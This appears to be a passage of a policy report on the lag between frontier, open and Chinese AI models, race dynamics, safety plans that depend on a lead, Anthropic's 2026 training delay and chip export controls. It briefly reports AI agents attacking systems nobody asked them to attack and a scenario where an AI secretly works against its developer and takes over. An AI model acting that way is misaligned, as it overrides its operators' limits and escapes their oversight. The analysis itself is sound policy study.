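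scaling01 found that Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis' main index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps. K3 did relatively well at those but was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) placed K3 in the top tier of AI models after it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages, which was one of the things K3 did best.

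Even within hacking, the gap between leaders and followers depends on the task. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

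Researchers also disagree about when the gap was smallest.

- Epoch AI found that it closed completely in mid-2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.
- The LessWrong study puts the smallest gap around the release of R1 in January 2025 and finds that it has grown since.
- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts the widest gap, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek V3, less than a month before R1. The smallest up to June 2026 was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4, the same model that CAISI put eight months behind.
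- Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that open models have caught up about twice as fast in each new era of language models.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study treats old models. yaroslavvb scored them all on a single 2026 index full of tasks too hard for any 2024 model. The old models' scores bunch together near the bottom, so a small error can match a model to one released several months before or after its true equal. The LessWrong study used benchmarks from each period and counted each one separately. On several of them, R1 reached levels that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached 4.3 months earlier.

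Cloutier and colleagues also used tests from each period but averaged the results into one score. By that measure, R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and open models closed the gap only in May 2025, when DeepSeek updated R1. Open models therefore took 4.3 months to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model if matching it on a few tests is enough, or 8.5 months if they have to match its average.

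Cloutier and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the gap keeps changing. A leading company finds a new way to make models useful, such as training them to reason, and moves ahead. Others work out how it did so, and the gap closes until the next advance. A measurement taken just after an advance will show a larger gap than one taken a few months later. In the latest era, which began with agents that can do long programming tasks, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Three eras are too few to establish that the catch-up time will keep halving.

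### Reliability in real work

Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but still preferred Fable for daily work. They thought this was partly because Anthropic had built better tools around its model and partly because benchmarks are a poor substitute for real tasks.

Open models are most clearly weaker at long or open-ended work. Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3 on a test of professional tasks, according to Mozilla. On the usual Elo scale, that means the judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 scored 41%.

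AISI also found a longer lag on longer tasks. On 70 short hacking problems, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI then had it attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had few such networks to test on, and none had defenders trying to stop the attack.

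Open models have practical advantages too. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that AI researchers he knew were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple. Open models are also often cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. About 70 attempts with V4 would therefore cost as much as one with Opus, which helps if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

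### Unreleased models

Public lags count from release dates. The lag between the dates when the two models were finished is

lag at completion = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also considered the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. If a leader waits 114 days and a follower waits 30, a public lag of 64 days becomes 148 days. If both wait equally long, the public figure is correct.

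Leaders probably wait longer than followers to release a finished model. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month. The wait was several months for GPT-4 and Mythos, so the true gap may sometimes be twice the gap between public releases. But followers rarely publish the dates when they finish their models, so outsiders can't calculate the correction properly.

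A backward-looking lag also leaves out how far ahead a leader's newest model is, even when testers have access to it. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. CAISI still found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a four-month-old model, Claude Opus 4.6. That four-month lag depends only on when closed models first reached GLM-5.2's level, so it would have been the same if Mythos Preview had scored 90%.

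### Three gaps that people confuse

The gap between open and closed models shows how soon anyone who can afford to run an open model can download one with a given ability. People with an ordinary gaming computer wait longer, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a machine matched frontier models within a year.

The gap between Chinese and American models is measured by country, whether or not the developers publish their weights. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Before July 2024, open models were much closer to the frontier than Chinese ones, thanks largely to Western releases such as Llama. Since then, open and Chinese models have trailed the frontier by almost the same amount in the LessWrong study, because most of the best open models are Chinese.

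The public's lag behind the frontier and China's lag behind the United States could easily diverge again. The best American open model in December 2026 was Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier. If Chinese developers had kept their weights private, the public would have been about six months behind instead of three, but China would have been no further behind the United States. Companies within a country also differ from the national average. Google was already behind the best Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, scaling01 found.

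The gap between the first and second closed developers matters most to a leader deciding whether it can slow down without losing its lead, and it is much shorter than the other two gaps. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on 19 February and lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored just below Gemini when it came out on 16 April, which put it 56 days behind. Measured the same way, open models are six months behind on average. Meta's closed Muse Spark was 62 days behind when it came out that April, so a rich company that had fallen well behind could get back to within about two months of the leaders.

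The differences between these scores are smaller than the margin of error, and the public ranking may have put the wrong company first. On the public scores, Anthropic was nearly two months behind Google in April, but its staff had been able to use a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. Mythos Preview's score, which scaling01 estimates at 161, was probably higher than that of any model Google or OpenAI had released by the end of April.

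## What does diffusion do to safety plans that depend on a lead?

A developer that is two months ahead can spend at most two months on extra safety work before a rival catches up. It will probably spend less, because it can't be sure how far ahead it is and may fear what the rival would do if it won. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how far this kind of competition pushes developers to take fewer safety precautions.

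### The 2013 race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity towards one another. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The importance of capability is µ. When µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

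If everybody knows everybody's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader can add precautions until these two payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e.

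Suppose the teams' enmity, e, is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If the second team halves the gap by copying some of the leader's methods, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.15. If the gap stays at 0.3 and the teams halve their enmity instead, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6.

With more teams, the best two are usually closer together. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so when e and µ are both 1, the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

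The risk is lower if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning and chooses the safety level s = µ/(en), where the benefit of cutting safety slightly further equals the added danger. When e and µ are both 1, the risk is 1 − 1/n, or 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The table gives the risk for some other values, calculated from the model's formulas.

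| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams (n) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Nobody has measured e or µ for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. The comparisons between rows are more useful. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case here, but Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high enough. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

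In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager question two of the model's assumptions. One is that a team with the slightest advantage is certain to win. If luck also plays a part, a team gains less by cutting corners, and making capabilities public often lowers the risk, because teams that find they are far apart compete less fiercely. The other is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers can too, the race becomes more dangerous, because losers tend to be weaker teams that took fewer precautions, and because each team is tempted to leave safety to the others.

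The model also has each team choose its safety level only once, whereas real developers can watch their rivals and change their minds. And it assumes that every precaution puts a team at a disadvantage, although some safety work, such as making a language model follow instructions reliably, also makes the product easier to sell.

### What a close race rules out

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) applied similar reasoning to publishing code and research. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, but he thought that around the time advanced AI arrives, it could bring competitors so close together that none could win the race while using a safety method that takes time or limits performance.

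A developer in a close race can't pause for long without losing its lead. Some safety work may be possible only after the AI exists, because researchers have to test their methods on the system itself. If that work takes six months, a developer with an eight-month lead can finish it and still be first, but one with a two-month lead has to skip most of it or let somebody else win.

Diffusion also removes the option of building AI that is safe but slower. A careful developer might, for example, want a person to approve each important action, which would make its AI much less useful than a rival's that acts alone. This is harder to sustain than a pause because it keeps reducing the developer's lead for as long as the competition lasts, rather than just once.

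Bostrom didn't think all openness had this effect. He thought publishing safety techniques or being open about a project's goals was probably good in both the short and long term.

### How much time the plans need

To avoid a close race, OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

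This promise helps most when there are very few projects. If one of two teams joins the other, the race is over, but if one of five does, the risk in the model (with public capabilities and e = µ = 1) falls only from 83% to 80%. The promise also doesn't cover the case where several companies reach the trigger at about the same time. OpenAI would judge whether a competitor shared its values.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a plan that relied on a national lead in an influential series of essays in 2024. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep a "healthy lead" over China, of perhaps two years, so that they could use up part of it at the most dangerous time, for instance by stopping for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He thought a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. His plan also required American companies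 to greatly improve their security, because he expected China to steal the necessary methods otherwise.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks plans by how much political will they require.

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which provides about ten years for safety work.
- In Plan B the US government secures one to three years.
- Plan C relies on the leading company, which spends its own lead of two to nine months.
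- Plan D is for a company whose leaders are mostly unwilling to slow down. A small team inside it does what it can with limited compute.
- Plan E is the name for almost no effort, where the main task is to increase political will.

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75% risk under Plan E. He still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes sense if the better plans are unlikely.

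AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a leader with even less time. A fictional American company finds signs that its most advanced AI is working against it, while a Chinese competitor that stole one of its earlier models is only about two months behind. In one ending, the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, and the US government protects its lead by giving it other American companies' computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

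The scenario's dates no longer look especially early. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

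### Which rival counts?

Whether any of these plans has enough time depends on which rivals the leader fears. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These gaps roughly match the measured lags.

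| Plan | Lead or time needed | Rival that sets the limit | Recent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's healthy lead | About 2 years | China | Rarely more than 6–12 months |
| Plan B | 1–3 years | China | Rarely more than 6–12 months |
| Plan C | 2–9 months | The next company, usually American | About 2 months in spring 2026 on public scores |
| Holding back a model while others repair software | As long as the repairs take | The best open-weight model | About 3–8 months |

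Plan A is missing from the table because no developer has ever had a lead close to ten years. An agreement would have to provide that time.

Aschenbrenner's plan and Plan B also need a longer lead than the United States has. A government could stop American companies from racing one another, but this would add only several months to the lead, rather than years, because the leading Chinese company would then limit it instead of the second American company.

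Plan C is barely possible. It is easier if the leader's unreleased model is stronger than anyone else's, but the leader may not know what its competitors haven't released.

Open-weight models determine how much time a lead provides mainly when the danger is misuse. If the danger is that the first very powerful AI escapes control, a closed company one month behind matters more than an open-weight one six months behind.

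Some followers may also take longer to overtake a leader that stopped than the measured lag suggests, because those that distill the leader's models or copy its methods would have less to copy. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible company in a Plan C situation, describes the extreme case, in which Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms. The leader could then slow down early and lose almost none of its lead over China, because China would slow down too. But the second American company would keep going at nearly full speed, because it has its own large research budget.

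### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. More than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work, including some of the most senior people who had been making the models more capable.

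Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It had already held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*), but that restricted customers more than Anthropic, whose staff already had access. With the 14-day wait, Anthropic also gives up some research time.

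Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he wanted to slow down. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. By 2026, AI was speeding up its own development, and researchers could learn a great deal from existing models. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought that "an extra year or two", well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

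*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident or specific concern caused the delay. Anthropic had raised $81 billion less than two weeks earlier in the largest stock-market launch on record, so it could afford to wait.

### How much time did it buy?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay to Anthropic's pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and existing models during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they discover.

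The 14-day wait would slow progress more if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over the research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. The total delay can exceed 14 days because each new model brings another wait. But each wait delays progress by less than 14 days, since researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

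These results come from one model of how AI research speeds up, and Lifland says his estimates for longer waits are very uncertain. Even so, they are far below the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But if the forecast of two or three days is right, Anthropic lost very little of its lead, so the delay is weak evidence that a leading company would give up a large part of one. Moving more than 100 people may be the larger sacrifice. The six weeks could still be valuable for their stated purpose of improving security, which would make it harder for someone to steal the model and wipe out the lead.

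Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if the company had finished pre-training one set of models and was about to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. Better evidence may come soon, since Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

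### Should the leader stop completely?

Amodei still opposes a full stop because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also believes a leading company can use its position to raise standards elsewhere, in what he calls a "race to the top". For example, other companies adopt its published safety methods or copy the practices that attract good job candidates.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley used hypothetical numbers to argue against Anthropic stopping alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if one of its competitors does. Then Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping. On this view, it should go only as fast as it has to in order to avoid falling behind.

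This reasoning assumes that Anthropic is much safer than its competitors, that nobody would follow its example if it stopped, and that its presence doesn't make the others hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts this, arguing that by racing to the top Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence. He considers its safety standards far too low to justify that. Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example without being first, though less effectively.

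The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects on moral grounds too. He argues that a company that may be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its competitors do. He calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would add up to 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He particularly criticizes Amodei for supporting longer waits only if other companies must accept them too.

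Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risk very small, but Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, making the risk that small would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and convince China that the United States was serious. If safety does take years, a lead of two months and a lead of nine are both far too short, so diffusion has made less difference than it seems.

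### What if AI does the safety work?

A short lead could allow much more safety research if AI did most of the work. Suppose a company has a three-month lead and AI makes the research ten times as fast. Its researchers could then do what would once have taken them 30 months. If a fifth of the work still has to happen at human speed, the research goes only about 3.6 times as fast overall, and they could do about 11 months of work in those three months.

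The roadmap for Plan C is built on this idea. It assumes that a responsible company is between 1 and 12 months ahead, and recommends saving the lead until AI can automate both AI research and continuing safety work. The company should then stop making its AI generally more capable, and use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy and good at safety research. Finally, it should let the AI manage further progress. It has to keep some of the lead for this stage, because the AI will need time to build safe successors before a less careful competitor overtakes it.

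Waiting makes each month of the pause more productive and lets researchers study the kind of AI they are worried about. It also means building very capable AI before knowing how to make it safe. People would have to check research by systems that might be deceiving them, and the roadmap expects human understanding to limit how fast the work goes. Lifland doubts that the companies' plans to use AI this way would solve the problem within a year or two. The roadmap says an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan, and it expects real companies to behave less sensibly.

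The roadmap also considers a plan that doesn't depend on keeping a lead. The leading developer could stop making its AI more capable, let competitors overtake it, put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever is ahead, much as OpenAI once promised to assist a rival. According to the roadmap, chief executives would almost never agree to this.

Diffusion can also help safety. If the leader publishes a cheap way to make AI safe, competitors can copy it as they have copied other methods, and it matters less who is ahead. If the method makes AI much slower or more expensive, competitors in a hurry probably won't use it.

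## Does controlling chips still control who can build advanced AI?

A government that wants to slow followers down, or just identify them, can try to control chips. The best-known case for this is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, who argue that chips have four properties that make them easier to govern than data or algorithms.

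- Large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class.
- Owners can keep other people from using them. A published algorithm is much harder to restrict, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried to limit access to the RSA encryption method.
- Inspectors can count them and measure their speed. They can't do the same for a company's talent.
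- Very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

Ownership is concentrated too, and becoming more so. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they rent much of it to others or use it for things like choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute. A regulator therefore has to know who rents the compute as well as who owns it.

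### The tools

Export controls prevent companies from selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries.

Reporting thresholds apply to large training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶.

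Know-your-customer rules, like those for banks, make cloud companies check who is renting their chips and report very large orders. Without such rules, a developer could train a large model on rented chips without the government knowing.

Checks built into the chips are the least developed of these tools. Manufacturers could limit how many other chips each one can exchange data with at high speed, so that buyers could run models on small groups of chips but not train very large models. They could also design chips that can't join a very large training run until several parties have approved it. Sastry and colleagues warn that some of these ideas still need basic research. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s despite their slower connections, which were a mild version of the first idea. A strict limit on the number of connected chips would be harder to get around.

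### What happens to a fixed threshold?

Suppose that training a model to give competent help with making a pathogen takes 10²⁶ operations today. As training methods improve, later models will need fewer operations for the same ability. The table shows how many they would need at three rates of improvement. Epoch AI's 2024 study found a rate of a little under threefold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 was tenfold. In January 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, although his figure may include some gains from better hardware.

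| Years from now | Threefold a year | Fourfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

A 10²⁶ threshold starts to miss new models with this ability almost immediately, while a 10²⁵ threshold covers them for another 12 to 25 months.

Pre-training DeepSeek's V4, for example, took roughly 10²⁵ operations, about a tenth of the California threshold and close to the European one. Yet US government testers estimated that it was only eight months behind the best American models.

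The same threshold also covers more models as developers spend more. Epoch AI expects 200 or more models to pass 10²⁶ operations by 2030, and most of them will be well behind the frontier by then. A fixed threshold therefore covers many ordinary models and still misses some dangerous ones.

Large runs also become harder to spot. At typical speeds, a run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 32,000 H100s busy for three months. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. That total tripled during the year, and such a run would have needed less than 0.2% of it.

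A regulator could lower the compute threshold every year, but the rules would soon cover universities and small companies that pose no danger. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would keep the number of regulated developers small, but would leave out those who reach the same capabilities later. Raising it makes sense if the leading developers are the first to encounter each new danger. Pilz and colleagues expect that they usually will be, and conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

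### Released weights, reasoning and distillation

Once a developer has published a model's weights, others can run it without the chips that were needed to train it. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of ten Nvidia H200s. Most people can't afford that many, but no regulator would notice a group of chips that small.

Ten chips can serve only a limited number of users, though. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, point out that AI companies typically spend 60 to 80% of their compute running models. They think chip controls matter most for uses that require running a model at very large scale, such as government surveillance of everyone's messages, and much less for uses that need only one person, such as hacking with a downloaded model.

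Export controls may even encourage Chinese developers to release their models' weights, though they don't fully explain why developers do so. A Chinese company that is short of chips can't serve many foreign customers, but if it publishes its model, hosting companies elsewhere can run it on their own chips. One analyst in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says this makes use of extra compute that other people have paid for.

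Reasoning models also weaken thresholds. A model that spends longer on a problem often does better, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability. But the extra reasoning needs chips too. Sam Winter-Levy argued for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that DeepSeek had got impressive results from reasoning with little compute and could almost certainly do far more with a lot. The number of operations in a training run is now a less reliable guide to what such a model can do, but the number of chips its developer has still matters.

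Distillation is a more serious problem for chip controls, because it lets a developer benefit from the compute used to train the teacher model without needing the chips that trained it. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei accepted that Chinese companies partly evade chip bans in this way. He thought it could bring them to within a few months of the American frontier but not let them match or pass it. Since then, Kimi K3.1 Pro has scored above all but one of the leading closed models on one index, though the best American developers have stronger models that they haven't released. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it, because Chinese laboratories also do serious engineering of their own.

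### Training across distant sites

Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that clusters would be harder to detect if developers could train a model across many small sites. This is hard because chips in an ordinary training run have to exchange huge amounts of data after every step, and internet connections are far too slow for that. Newer methods let each site train by itself for many steps and then share a compressed summary of its changes to the model.

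Participants in different places worked over the internet to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026 its developers described the run as the largest of its kind so far. It took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a little more than GPT-3. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 200 times larger.

So far, nobody has publicly trained anything close to a frontier model this way. Large companies split training runs among several data centres, but each centre is big enough to find. The method threatens compute thresholds more than the detection of frontier runs. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as in the table, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²³ in four years, which is less than Covenant-72B used.

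### DeepSeek as a test case

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that American export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have backfired, because limited access to chips pushed Chinese companies to invent more efficient methods. China would eventually make its own leading chips as well, and would then have both better methods and the chips to run them on. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could buy chips on the black market or use chips in other countries.

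Amodei replied within days. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, but most of his argument can be checked without trusting him. If the cost of training a model of a given ability falls fourfold a year, and a model at V3's level would have cost about half as much as the better American models a year earlier, then V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is $45 million, so V3 was roughly on trend, though it was new for a Chinese company to get there first.

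He also thought that cheaper training would make companies spend more, because each dollar would buy a better model. He estimated that AI smarter than nearly all humans at nearly everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have that many chips, and thought the controls would determine whether any Chinese company did too.

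Heim and Huang put more weight on timing. DeepSeek had trained on H800s, which were legal until October 2023 and worked about as well as H100s for its purposes. Since the controls did not cover H800s until then, they could hardly have failed by January 2025. Heim and Huang expected the real test to come when Chinese companies needed to replace or expand their data centres. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributed half the gap to less efficient training and half to less efficient use of data. He also said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that the embargo on high-end chips was.

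Brookings is probably right that scarcity influenced DeepSeek's methods. A company with faster connections between its chips would have had less reason to work so hard on moving data efficiently. But Heim and Huang note that DeepSeek had many chips to experiment with, and may have needed them to find its efficiency gains. Scarcity also gives a country a lasting advantage only if its companies keep what they learn from it to themselves, and DeepSeek published its methods, so richer companies could use them on larger clusters.

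Amodei's confidence looks less justified now. Fortune (2026) reported in July that many observers, including him, had expected China to take at least another six months to produce a model as good as Kimi K3. But K3 isn't a clean test of export controls, because America's actual controls had many loopholes.

### Holes in the controls

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Each time, Nvidia designed a chip that complied, first the H800 and then the H20. The H20 is slow for training but has a lot of memory and runs models well. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the US government required a licence for the chip. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration reversed this three months later. China then restricted H20 imports.

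In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it, including the controls on model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

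The H200 went through a similar reversal. In 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell this much better chip to China. The chips had to pass through the United States so that it could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*). An American official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

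Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then announced in November that it was no longer shipping them (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations alone cover nearly 300,000, although courts have not yet tested most of those allegations. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

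Amodei had written that $1 billion of trade could be hidden, but that even $10 billion would be hard to hide. At the prices in the Supermicro case, Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled works out to about $12 billion. Much of the smuggling was eventually discovered, but only after the chips had gone.

Renting was easier still, because it was mostly legal. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, filled data centres in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and rented them to large Chinese companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide companies based in China with more than a set amount of compute, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3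 would be well over that limit. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for American companies.

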